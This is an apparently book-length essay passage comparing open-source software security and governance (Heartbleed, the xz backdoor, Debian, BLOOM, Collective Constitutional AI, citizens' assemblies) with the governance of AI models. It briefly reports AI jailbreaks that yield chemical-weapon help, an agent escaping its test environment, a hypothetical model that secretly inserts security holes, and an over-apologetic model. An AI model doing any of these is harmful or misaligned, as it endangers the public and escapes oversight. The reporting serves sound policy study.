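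The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's public code for more than two years. In spring 2014, a Google researcher and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon, which gave the flaw its name, found it independently within days of each other. OpenSSL released a fix on April 7. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. The share was about 11 percent two days after disclosure and 3 percent after two months. The researchers also emailed the operators of some vulnerable servers. Within about a week, 39.5 percent of those operators had patched, compared with 26.8 percent of a group they had not yet contacted.

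Very few people maintained OpenSSL. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, wrote that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working full time. The companies that relied on it were free riding on a very large scale. Soon after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation persuaded Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies to pledge $3.9 million over three years to neglected projects, and some of that money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

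James Walden found in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) that by the end of 2016 OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month, had simplified the code, and had found and fixed 91 more flaws. He concluded that a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody has looked for more. Likewise, a newly published AI model may have no reported problems only because nobody has looked for them.

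### Who pays the maintainers, and what happens when they leave

The money that followed Heartbleed went mostly to famous projects. In 2024, Tidelift, which sells support for open-source software and pays maintainers, surveyed maintainers about their work. Sixty percent described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, and the same share had quit or considered quitting. Paid maintainers were 55 percent more likely to follow key security practices. Tidelift profits from that conclusion, and careful maintainers may also find it easier to get paid, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference comes from the pay.

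In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues followed 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that the core developers of 315 had left. New developers took over 128 of those, or 41 percent, mainly because they used the software themselves. Many of them had trouble getting permission to change the code. This obstacle frustrates honest volunteers, but it also protects projects from people who would misuse that access.

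### The xz backdoor

Most versions of Linux include xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. For years its only maintainer was Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. The following year, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Collin answered that this was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Nobody has traced the complaining accounts to real people, and they may well have belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan.

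By early 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions of the program. A year later Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged release files, so someone reading the public repository would have missed it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software in March 2024 when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, warned Linux distributors and published his findings on March 29. The distributors withdrew the compromised versions almost at once, before the backdoor had spread much beyond test editions of Linux.

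Once Freund was suspicious, open code helped him a great deal because he could investigate another project's software without asking permission. But the routine checks had failed. Collin trusted Jia Tan because of more than two years of good work, and open-source communities normally choose their leaders on that basis. An attacker with enough patience, or enough salaried staff, can meet that standard. Many of the projects that most need new maintainers are also poorly equipped to investigate candidates.

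### The Linux kernel and the University of Minnesota

Communities can also punish people who abuse their trust. In 2020 two University of Minnesota researchers used false names to send the Linux kernel's developers a few deliberately flawed patches. They were testing whether reviewers would notice, and had not asked them for permission. In April 2021, after the same research group sent new patches that appeared useless, the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university and began to remove its earlier work.

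The university suspended the research, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Volunteers then examined 435 past contributions. They judged 349 of them correct and found 39 that still needed repair; most of the rest had already been fixed or no longer mattered. None of the deliberately flawed patches had got through. The kernel's advisory board asked the university to have experienced developers check its researchers' patches before they were submitted.

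The ban brought results within days, without any court. But it was a collective punishment that fell on students and staff who had nothing to do with the study, well short of Ostrom's graduated sanctions. It worked because the university had a reputation to protect and wanted to keep contributing. Neither reason applied to Jia Tan, whose account was disposable. An AI community could punish a university laboratory or a known company in the same way, but this would not work against an anonymous user.

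### What AI did to volunteer maintainers

Almost anyone can now use AI to look for flaws in code, and at first this mostly produced junk. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. During 2025, curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws, filled with AI-written reports of problems that did not exist. Some described functions that were not in the program. Stenberg says in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that fewer than one report in twenty was valid. He required people to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans failed too, because people could open new accounts the next day. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

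The junk then largely disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that since March the project has received more reports than before, and much better ones. Good reports are welcome, but they can create even more work than junk. Suppose a project receives 40 reports a month and 5 percent are valid. Its volunteers must dismiss 38 reports and repair two flaws. If reports double to 80 and half are valid, they have 40 flaws to repair.

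AI has also found many flaws that human readers missed. The security company AISLE used it to find all twelve of the flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. Some had been in the code for more than twenty years and went unnoticed even after Heartbleed made the library famous. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners found flaws faster than anyone could check and fix them. AI is now providing the scrutiny that Raymond wanted from human readers, but there are too few people to write and test the patches.

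In 2026, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to help maintainers cope, ITOps Times and the Linux Foundation reported. That would pay for about 83 programmers for one year at $150,000 each. Several of the donors sell the tools used to find the flaws, so it is reasonable to expect them to share the cost of repair.

The Linux Foundation also started Akrites, a group of companies that find and fix flaws in critical open-source software. It promised that repairs would go back to each project "on maintainers' terms", and that Akrites would act as "maintainer of last resort" for packages nobody looks after. Some developers were suspicious. In an exchange on Openwall (2026), one had heard that Akrites would take over any project that repaired its flaws too slowly, and another replied that the announcement covered only packages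 with no active maintainer. That limit respects the volunteers, but Akrites would not have stepped in at xz, because Jia Tan was actively maintaining it.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Outsiders find flaws in AI models too, but they have far fewer places to report them. In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system modelled on software security, in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, counted 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) sets out the three parts of the proposal:

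- a standard report form, with rules of good faith such as protecting users' privacy
- a safe harbour, meaning a promise by developers not to sue honest testers or close their accounts
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every affected developer and keep a public record of repairs

Testers need the safe harbour because they often have to break a developer's rules to do their work. To find out whether a model will help make a weapon, for example, they must ask it to, which most terms of use forbid. The centre matters because a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) often works on several companies' models.

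Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks were in scope only 27 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for ordinary security failures, which were more like the flaws companies already knew how to fix.

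Each part of the proposal has since made some progress. In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does. The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research. However, HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). A company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor, so people who test AI behaviour still run some legal risk.

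Longpre's group released a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. A tester answers at least six questions, and the tool prepares a report for every developer, coordinator and database that the flaw concerns. While designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) surveyed 12 existing systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. They concluded that AI flaw reporting was "decades behind" software flaw reporting. FLARE-AI will not close that gap by itself. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it gets flaws fixed sooner.

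Some existing channels also require secrecy that software researchers would reject. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers required testers to sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date, and Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws the company had fixed. Other developers may be even harder to reach. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

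Barton-Cooper and Gleave both test models professionally and would benefit from better channels, but their comparison with software is fair. A 90-day embargo gives a developer time to fix a flaw before testers can publish it, whereas a permanent embargo lets the developer do nothing. There is good reason for some lasting secrecy, because a full jailbreak for weapons questions remains dangerous as long as it works on any model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential, while letting testers describe the problem in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay.

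Anthropic came close to this arrangement after the dispute over Fable 5. Along with its draft severity scale, it opened a programme for reporting ways to get hacking help from the model. Testers are unpaid, but they do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic offered these terms only after a government shutdown, and they do not cover biology.

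### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. They plan to build open tools for protecting software and AI agents, and they oppose "blanket restrictions" on open models. Their main example is the July breach of Hugging Face, where staff fell back on an open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

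OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. According to The Stack, Dario Amodei cited the danger that people would turn open models into weapons. Their absence matters because they know more than most others about what the strongest models can do and how people try to misuse them.

On September 2, Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. This was sensible because competitors are more likely to contribute to a project that Nvidia does not control. The alliance is still tied to the industry, though, since its members build or sell much of what it aims to secure.

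The alliance's early output was modest. Nvidia published NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit. Some other contributions, such as Hugging Face's Safetensors file format, are useful but older than the alliance. The most ambitious project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which was still a proposal when THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* described it. Members would confidentially report accidents and near misses involving AI, SAFE would warn the people affected, and experts would turn repeated failures into tests and recommended settings. After an agent broke out of its test environment, for example, they might recommend cutting off internet access by default and stopping an agent automatically when its limits are unclear.

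Through SAFE, companies could learn a lot about failures that they now keep to themselves. But SAFE would depend on companies volunteering their most embarrassing incidents, and no company would have to adopt a recommended setting. An exchange without OpenAI and Anthropic would also miss many of the incidents most worth studying.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The two companies did cooperate on a disclosure. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, they announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms, and the exact dates of discovery.

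By then the news had been coming out in pieces for days:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes research on a theoretical attack on newer, quantum-resistant cryptography |
| December 2 | US agencies announce that AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urges the most sensitive networks to replace it faster |
| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms that the discovery is new, valid and separate from Anthropic's research |
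| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their models found the weaknesses |

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) calls the process "messy and confusing". With so little information, people online speculated that banks might be days or weeks from disaster. Officials on both sides of the Atlantic denied any immediate threat, but outsiders had no way to check. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that even the British agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels.

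Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason for secrecy.

The usual procedure does not suit the December weaknesses well. They are in the underlying mathematics, so no single maintainer can patch them. The remedy is to replace the affected algorithms with post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and this takes years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to switch their own by mid-2027. If the two companies published everything after 90 days, they would expose everyone who had not finished switching.

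A compromise would be to name the affected algorithms and keep the attacks secret. Project Zero has done something similar since 2025, announcing within a week which product it has found a flaw in, without the details. Naming the algorithms would reassure people who do not use them and prompt those who do to act sooner. But it would also tell attackers where to look, and with a capable model that hint might be enough to find the attacks. Defenders can also act without knowing which algorithms are affected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several older encryption methods, which gave them a list to work from.

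The longer secrecy lasts, the harder it is to defend. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, as two teams once found Heartbleed, so a third group may soon find them too. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also had their own reasons to control the news, since they opposed limits on this kind of research. An agreed publication date, even one several years away, would reassure outsiders that the secrecy will end. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that eight technology companies, including these two, backed the call for a faster switch, but none of the public statements set a publication date.

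### When the people with the flaw do not want it fixed

Most people will get the new cryptography without doing anything. Ollie Whitehouse of the British agency said that devices with automatic updates would receive it and that it already protected about 70 percent of the country's internet traffic. A patch repairs software for everyone who installs it, and most people want to install it because they would be the ones robbed in an attack.

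People who have a copy of a published AI model don't have to accept updates to it, and the Linux Foundation's comparison with open-source software doesn't address how this affects repairs.

| | Open-source software | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write a repair | Maintainers, or anyone else | The developer | The developer, or anyone else |
| How it reaches users | They install it, often automatically | The developer changes its own servers | They choose to download a new version |
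| What a misuser can do | Attack people who have not updated | Look for another flaw | Keep the old version |

By this measure a closed model is easier to repair than ordinary software, and an open one is much harder. After two months, only 3 percent of sites were still unpatched against Heartbleed. That was a good result, because each repaired server left attackers one fewer to exploit. In the earlier example, 10,000 people had a dangerous model and each might cause a disaster, for a total risk of 63 percent. Suppose 97 percent of them switch to a safer version. If the 300 who keep the old version are a random selection, the risk falls to about 3 percent. If they include everyone who might misuse it, the risk stays at 63 percent. The second case is closer to what we should expect, because people who want a model without safeguards are the least likely to install them.

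Patching still works when the flaw harms the person who has the model. Files in older formats for storing weights could contain a hidden program that ran on the user's computer when they opened the file. Hugging Face's Safetensors format prevents this, and people adopted it widely without a law requiring it because it protected them. They would have the same reason to replace a model that secretly inserted security holes into their code.

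Reporting a flaw that harms other people to the model's developer may improve the next version, but it can't repair the copies already in use. The people who maintain the likely targets can still act. If a tester finds that an open model can break into a particular browser, the browser's developers need the report at least as urgently as the model's developer does, and coordinated disclosure already gives them a way to receive it. They can repair the browser, and most of its users will accept the update.

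## Communities and the public writing the rules

Many of the programmers who maintain open-source software also decide together how to run their projects. Some people want to govern AI models the same way, through the volunteers who help build them or through the wider public. Volunteers have some power because a project that ignores them may lose their work. When a company invites the public to comment, people have nothing similar to withhold, and the company usually keeps the final decision.

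### How Debian governs itself

Debian is a free operating system based on Linux, and volunteers have developed it since 1993. They adopted a constitution in 1998. Under the version ratified in March 2022 (Debian, 2022), the project's roughly 1,000 developers, who maintain part of the system or do other useful work for it, can vote, but people who only use Debian cannot.

The developers elect a project leader every year. "None of the above" is always on the ballot, and if it wins, they hold the election again. They can also remove a leader mid-term. One developer with five supporters can introduce a resolution. With ten supporters, a resolution can immediately suspend a disputed decision, and the developers then vote on whether to keep it suspended until the main vote.

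| What the developers want to do | Majority they need |
|---|---|
| Remove the leader, or overturn a decision by the leader | Simple majority |
| Overturn the committee that settles technical disputes | 2 to 1 |
| Change the constitution or the founding documents | 3 to 1 |

The leader appoints the people who admit and expel developers but cannot reverse their decisions, which makes it harder to get rid of critics.

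Debian also requires only a small turnout. At least 1.5 × √N of its N developers must support a proposal for it to pass, which is 48 people if there are 1,000 developers and 95 if there are 4,000. Because this threshold grows more slowly than the membership, a project can grow without its proposals becoming impossible to pass.

This is close to Ostrom's principle that people should have a say in the rules they live under, but Debian's rules cover only how the software is made. One of its founding documents requires licences to allow any kind of use, and changing that would take a 3 to 1 majority. A self-governing community may therefore choose not to restrict harmful uses, as Debian has.

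### How volunteers built BLOOM

BigScience, the collaboration that trained BLOOM in 2022, tried to bring this kind of organisation to a large language model. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) report in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* that the organisers sent 200 to 300 personal invitations and then opened the project to everyone. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations joined working groups on subjects such as data and modelling. The French government subsidised their use of a public supercomputer.

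The volunteers also wrote an ethical charter listing values such as inclusivity, openness, responsibility and multilingualism, which helped to explain choices like training BLOOM on dozens of languages. The charter had no legal force, so BigScience wrote some of the concerns behind it into the model's responsible AI licence.

Hugging Face, which coordinated BigScience, had between 12 and 45 employees working on it full time. Only its staff dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. Even so, a developer from EleutherAI, another volunteer group, told Linåker and colleagues that "committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus" and that BigScience had spent a lot of time finding compromises.

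### Who has the final say in open models

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including BigScience. Companies ran four of the projects, research institutes ran five, and grassroots communities ran the other five.

| Who runs it | Projects | Examples | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4 | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company's own staff |
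| One or more research institutes | 5 | OLMo, OpenGPT-X | The main institute, or the partners under a joint agreement |
| A grassroots community | 5 | BLOOM, Pythia, Bielik | Usually a core group at the nonprofit or company that sponsors it |

The researchers deliberately chose varied projects that involved some collaboration, so community projects are probably much rarer overall than the five in 14 in their sample. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which ran one project in the sample and coordinated another.

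Even in the grassroots projects, members had much more influence over the materials than over the model. The Polish foundation SpeakLeash has about 100 active members on Discord. Its community built tools for collecting data and gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic language, but the founders make the critical decisions about training its Bielik models. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that even when a model is open, its creators and main contributors decide whether and how to publish it.

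The way people build models partly explains this. A Debian developer can look after one small program and make most decisions about it alone. A large training run is a single expensive job on a machine that few people are allowed to use. Because 1,000 volunteers can't each run their own version, whoever controls the computing time can overrule everyone else.

### The Collective Constitutional AI experiment

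In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. The nonprofit had begun holding "Alignment Assemblies" on AI earlier that year, according to its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a constitution, a list of principles that its employees had chosen. During training, an AI grader compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the model learns to give answers of that kind.

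Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain how they replaced the employees' list with a public one:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, because people in the pilots had sent in confused statements.
2. Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. They voted on one another's statements and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
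3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by how well both groups liked it.
5. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" became part of a principle that begins "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism".
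6. They trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

The score in step 4 is the share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. Suppose 70 percent of participants are in group A and 30 percent are in group B. If 95 percent of A and 40 percent of B support a statement, 78.5 percent of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72, so a large majority could not outvote the smaller group. The scoring also kept disagreements out of the constitution. Participants were divided over whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, and the constitution took neither side.

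The researchers kept the 95 most popular ideas from the public to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They had no better reference point for length and worried that a very different constitution might not work in training.

### What changed in the model

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts and values. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. The resulting models were much more alike than these differences suggest. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and users found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, most clearly on disability and physical appearance. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the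 other model refused to answer.

Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the only clear difference on the tests the company chose was the small drop in bias. Perhaps the public and the company mostly wanted the same behaviour. But the researchers also gave both models the same practice questions, some of which had little to do with the public's new principles, and Anthropic called this "likely a mistake". They also had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution.

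Technical choices that nobody voted on also affected the models a great deal. Too much of the training in early versions rewarded harmlessness, and one model responded to "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses. Engineers fixed this by changing the weight they gave to one kind of data. Even when a public constitution expresses what people want, whoever sets those weights still has a lot of control over how the model behaves.

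Participants in the experiment also never discussed whether Anthropic should release the model or to whom, because moderators accepted only rules for the model's behaviour that a constitution could implement. That limit was sensible for training a chatbot, but it led them to delete a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records.

### What companies have done with public input since

Anthropic used a little of the result, adding a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution of its Claude 3 models in March 2024. In January 2026 it published a new 79-page constitution. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Abiri objects that this document never refers to the public experiment and places Anthropic's instructions above everyone else's. Abiri reads the 50 percent overlap as 50 percent divergence and argues that Anthropic ignored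 evidence that public input works. The two models behaved similarly, however, so the practical loss looks smaller than Abiri suggests. Abiri's stronger point is that publishing a rule doesn't make a company accountable to the people it affects.

OpenAI has instead compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, the rulebook for how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

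That 80 percent is hard to interpret because the ranking model had learned from earlier data on human preferences, and it may have agreed with people partly for that reason rather than because they liked the rules. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the changes matched what they meant. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* confirmed that staff from across the company approve the final text and that public feedback is one of several inputs.

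Other exercises have been larger or more deliberative, but just as advisory. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had 1,545 people in four countries discuss how chatbots should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project later ran Global Dialogues, a series of surveys of about 1,000 people each, drawn from dozens of countries. In May 2026 California opened an online consultation on AI to every resident. By October its participants had given the most support to holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting the industry's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). One participant wanted models tested for bias before release. The recommendations will help guide state policy, but neither the state nor any company has to follow them.

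*Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) describes a small pilot in Montréal that collected 443 prompts (instructions for an AI model) from residents, including disability, immigrant and seniors' groups, for use in city planning. In one version, groups could veto a prompt whose results they considered harmful, which took it out of use until reviewers had looked at it. On disputed planning questions, the model recommended a compromise 24 percent of the time with one person's prompt and about half the time with the shared ones. In tests on invented incidents, the veto cut the average time to fix a harmful output from 30.5 hours to 5.6. A veto like this could work for a city that agrees to use only approved prompts, but it would not affect someone running the same model at home.

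### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left the site. When users protested, it withdrew the change and offered them votes on future policies. Users would vote on any proposal that attracted more than 7,000 comments, and the result would bind Facebook if at least 30 percent of active users took part.

| Vote | Active users | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
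|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | 0.32 percent | About 75 percent for the new terms | Accepted the result |
| June 2012 | More than 900 million | 0.04 percent | 87 percent against the changes | Made the changes |
| December 2012 | More than 1 billion | 0.06 percent | 88 percent against the changes | Made the changes and ended the votes |

In 2009, users voted for Facebook's proposal and the company waived its 30 percent turnout rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In 2012, users twice voted against the company's proposals, and Facebook applied the rule both times. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that Facebook's lawyer promised to lower the threshold after the 2009 vote, but it was still 30 percent three years later. Researchers had already called the system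 "democracy theatre".

Facebook's growth made the rules increasingly lopsided, as eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out. The 7,000 comments became easier to collect, while the number of voters needed for a binding result rose from about 60 million to more than 300 million. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012), Facebook's vice president for communications, gave other reasons for ending the votes: the comment rule encouraged people to post many comments rather than useful ones, and Facebook was now a listed company that answered to regulators around the world.

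In Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), which announced the final result, Facebook said it had made substantial efforts to notify people by email and in their news feeds. But *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, analysed 5,269 comments from the time of the last vote and found that a lack of notice was a common complaint. Some people found Facebook's message in a spam folder after voting had closed. Better notice would have raised turnout, but almost certainly not from 0.06 percent to 30 percent for a vote on a privacy policy.

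Under Debian's formula, a proposal would have needed only about 49,000 supporters among Facebook's 1.06 billion active users. About twelve times that many people, 589,141, voted to keep the old rules in December 2012. But such a low threshold would be dangerous on a site where anyone can open an account, because a company or government could organise 49,000 votes. Debian can use a low threshold because each voter has already done some work for the project.

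The more basic difference is that Facebook could abolish its users' voting rights, a power Debian's leader does not have over the project's members. A company that wanted to share control of an AI model with its users would have to establish their voting rights in something it could not change alone, such as a contract, a law or the rules of an independent trust.

### Are the participants representative?

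More than 600,000 people voted in December 2012, but they were the ones who happened to hear about the vote and cared enough to take part. A random sample of 1,000 users would have shown users' overall preferences to within about three percentage points. Citizens' assemblies also rely on random selection. Organisers choose members by lottery, adjust the group to match the population, and give members time to hear from experts and discuss the evidence before making recommendations.

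The lottery doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can decline. The organisers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. From these volunteers, the organisers chose about 110 to match the country in age, education and other characteristics, including concern about climate change. People who distrust politics or cannot spare the weekends may still stay away. Paying members and covering childcare help. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* describes a September 2026 policy brief that urges the European Union to do more to include marginalised groups.

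Ireland provides some evidence that a small group can reflect a country's views reasonably well. In 2017, 64 percent of the citizens' assembly members who voted on the question favoured allowing abortion for any reason. The following year, 66 percent of voters in a referendum supported repealing the constitutional ban. The questions differed, but the assembly was a better guide to public opinion than many politicians had expected.

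The AI exercises have left out some of the people affected. Anthropic's sample was entirely American and excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, though they too can be victims of deepfakes or fraud. OpenAI required its participants to read English. Even a sample that matches the general population will contain few people from the groups most likely to suffer a particular harm. A sample of 1,000 people may include nobody whose photographs have been turned into pornography, so organisers would also need to invite victims to give evidence.

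### What can non-experts decide?

Most people cannot judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but they can learn enough to weigh evidence from people who know. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care. Compared with a control group, the participants moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most. This is evidence that ordinary people can change their minds about difficult subjects, though it does not prove that their new opinions were right.

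Experts can estimate how much releasing a model would help researchers and how much it would increase the risk of a serious attack. But how much risk people should accept for that benefit is partly a question of values, on which biologists have no special authority. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took on a similar question about genetic engineering in the 1970s. In the tiered scheme that Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel proposed, an assembly could help set the level of danger at which a model moves from open download to restricted access, and specialists could test whether each model reaches that level.

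The organisers would still have a lot of influence because they would choose the experts and word the questions. If an AI company paid for the assembly and chose the speakers, it could steer the answer without lying. Also, some evidence about dangerous models is secret, so members might have to trust officials' summaries of it.

### Power over release

None of the AI consultations gave the public a binding vote on whether to release a model. Citizens' assemblies often lack formal power too. French President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a 150-citizen climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. British Columbia committed itself more firmly and put its assembly's plan for a new voting system to a referendum in 2005. Almost 58 percent of voters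 supported the plan, but it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60 percent.

Governments act on many of the recommendations from public deliberations. In 2020 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, examined 55 deliberations for which it had data. In about three-quarters of them, authorities carried out more than half of the proposals. Many of the deliberations concerned local matters such as planning, and governments may be more likely to report successes than failures.

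Taiwan has the most useful precedent for AI. In March 2024 its government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the people who replied. They met online in small groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of famous people. The participants had no power over the platforms, so they depended on the state to act. That summer the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements.

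An assembly would be too slow to judge each new model. Britain's assembly met over several weekends between January and May, about as long as Epoch AI estimates open models take to catch up with closed ones in general ability. An assembly would be better suited to setting standing rules, such as what tests a developer must pass before publishing weights and who may grant exceptions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for a global assembly, independent of both governments and AI laboratories, that could slow the development of dangerous AI. Such an assembly would have a stronger claim to speak for people outside the United States and China than either government has. But it could not make a developer in either country stop unless that country's government agreed to enforce its decision.

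An assembly might also decide that the safest rule is to ban the release of certain models. That would address the complaint that a few officials or companies had made the choice for everyone, but it would not make the ban easier to enforce.

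## Local review committees: the record of recombinant DNA

Residents have more power over a nearby laboratory than a global assembly would have over an AI developer, because a city can close a building. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered using that power to stop Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from working with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different species. The city had a board of residents study the question, then allowed most of the research under conditions. The debate had begun two years earlier, when scientists asked one another to stop some experiments that used the technique.

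### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert genes from an animal tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg put off the experiment. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that researchers at a 1973 conference decided to make such worries public. The next year Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists to postpone the riskiest kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

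No law backed the request, but researchers seem to have respected it. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public funding, and researchers expected the pause to be short.

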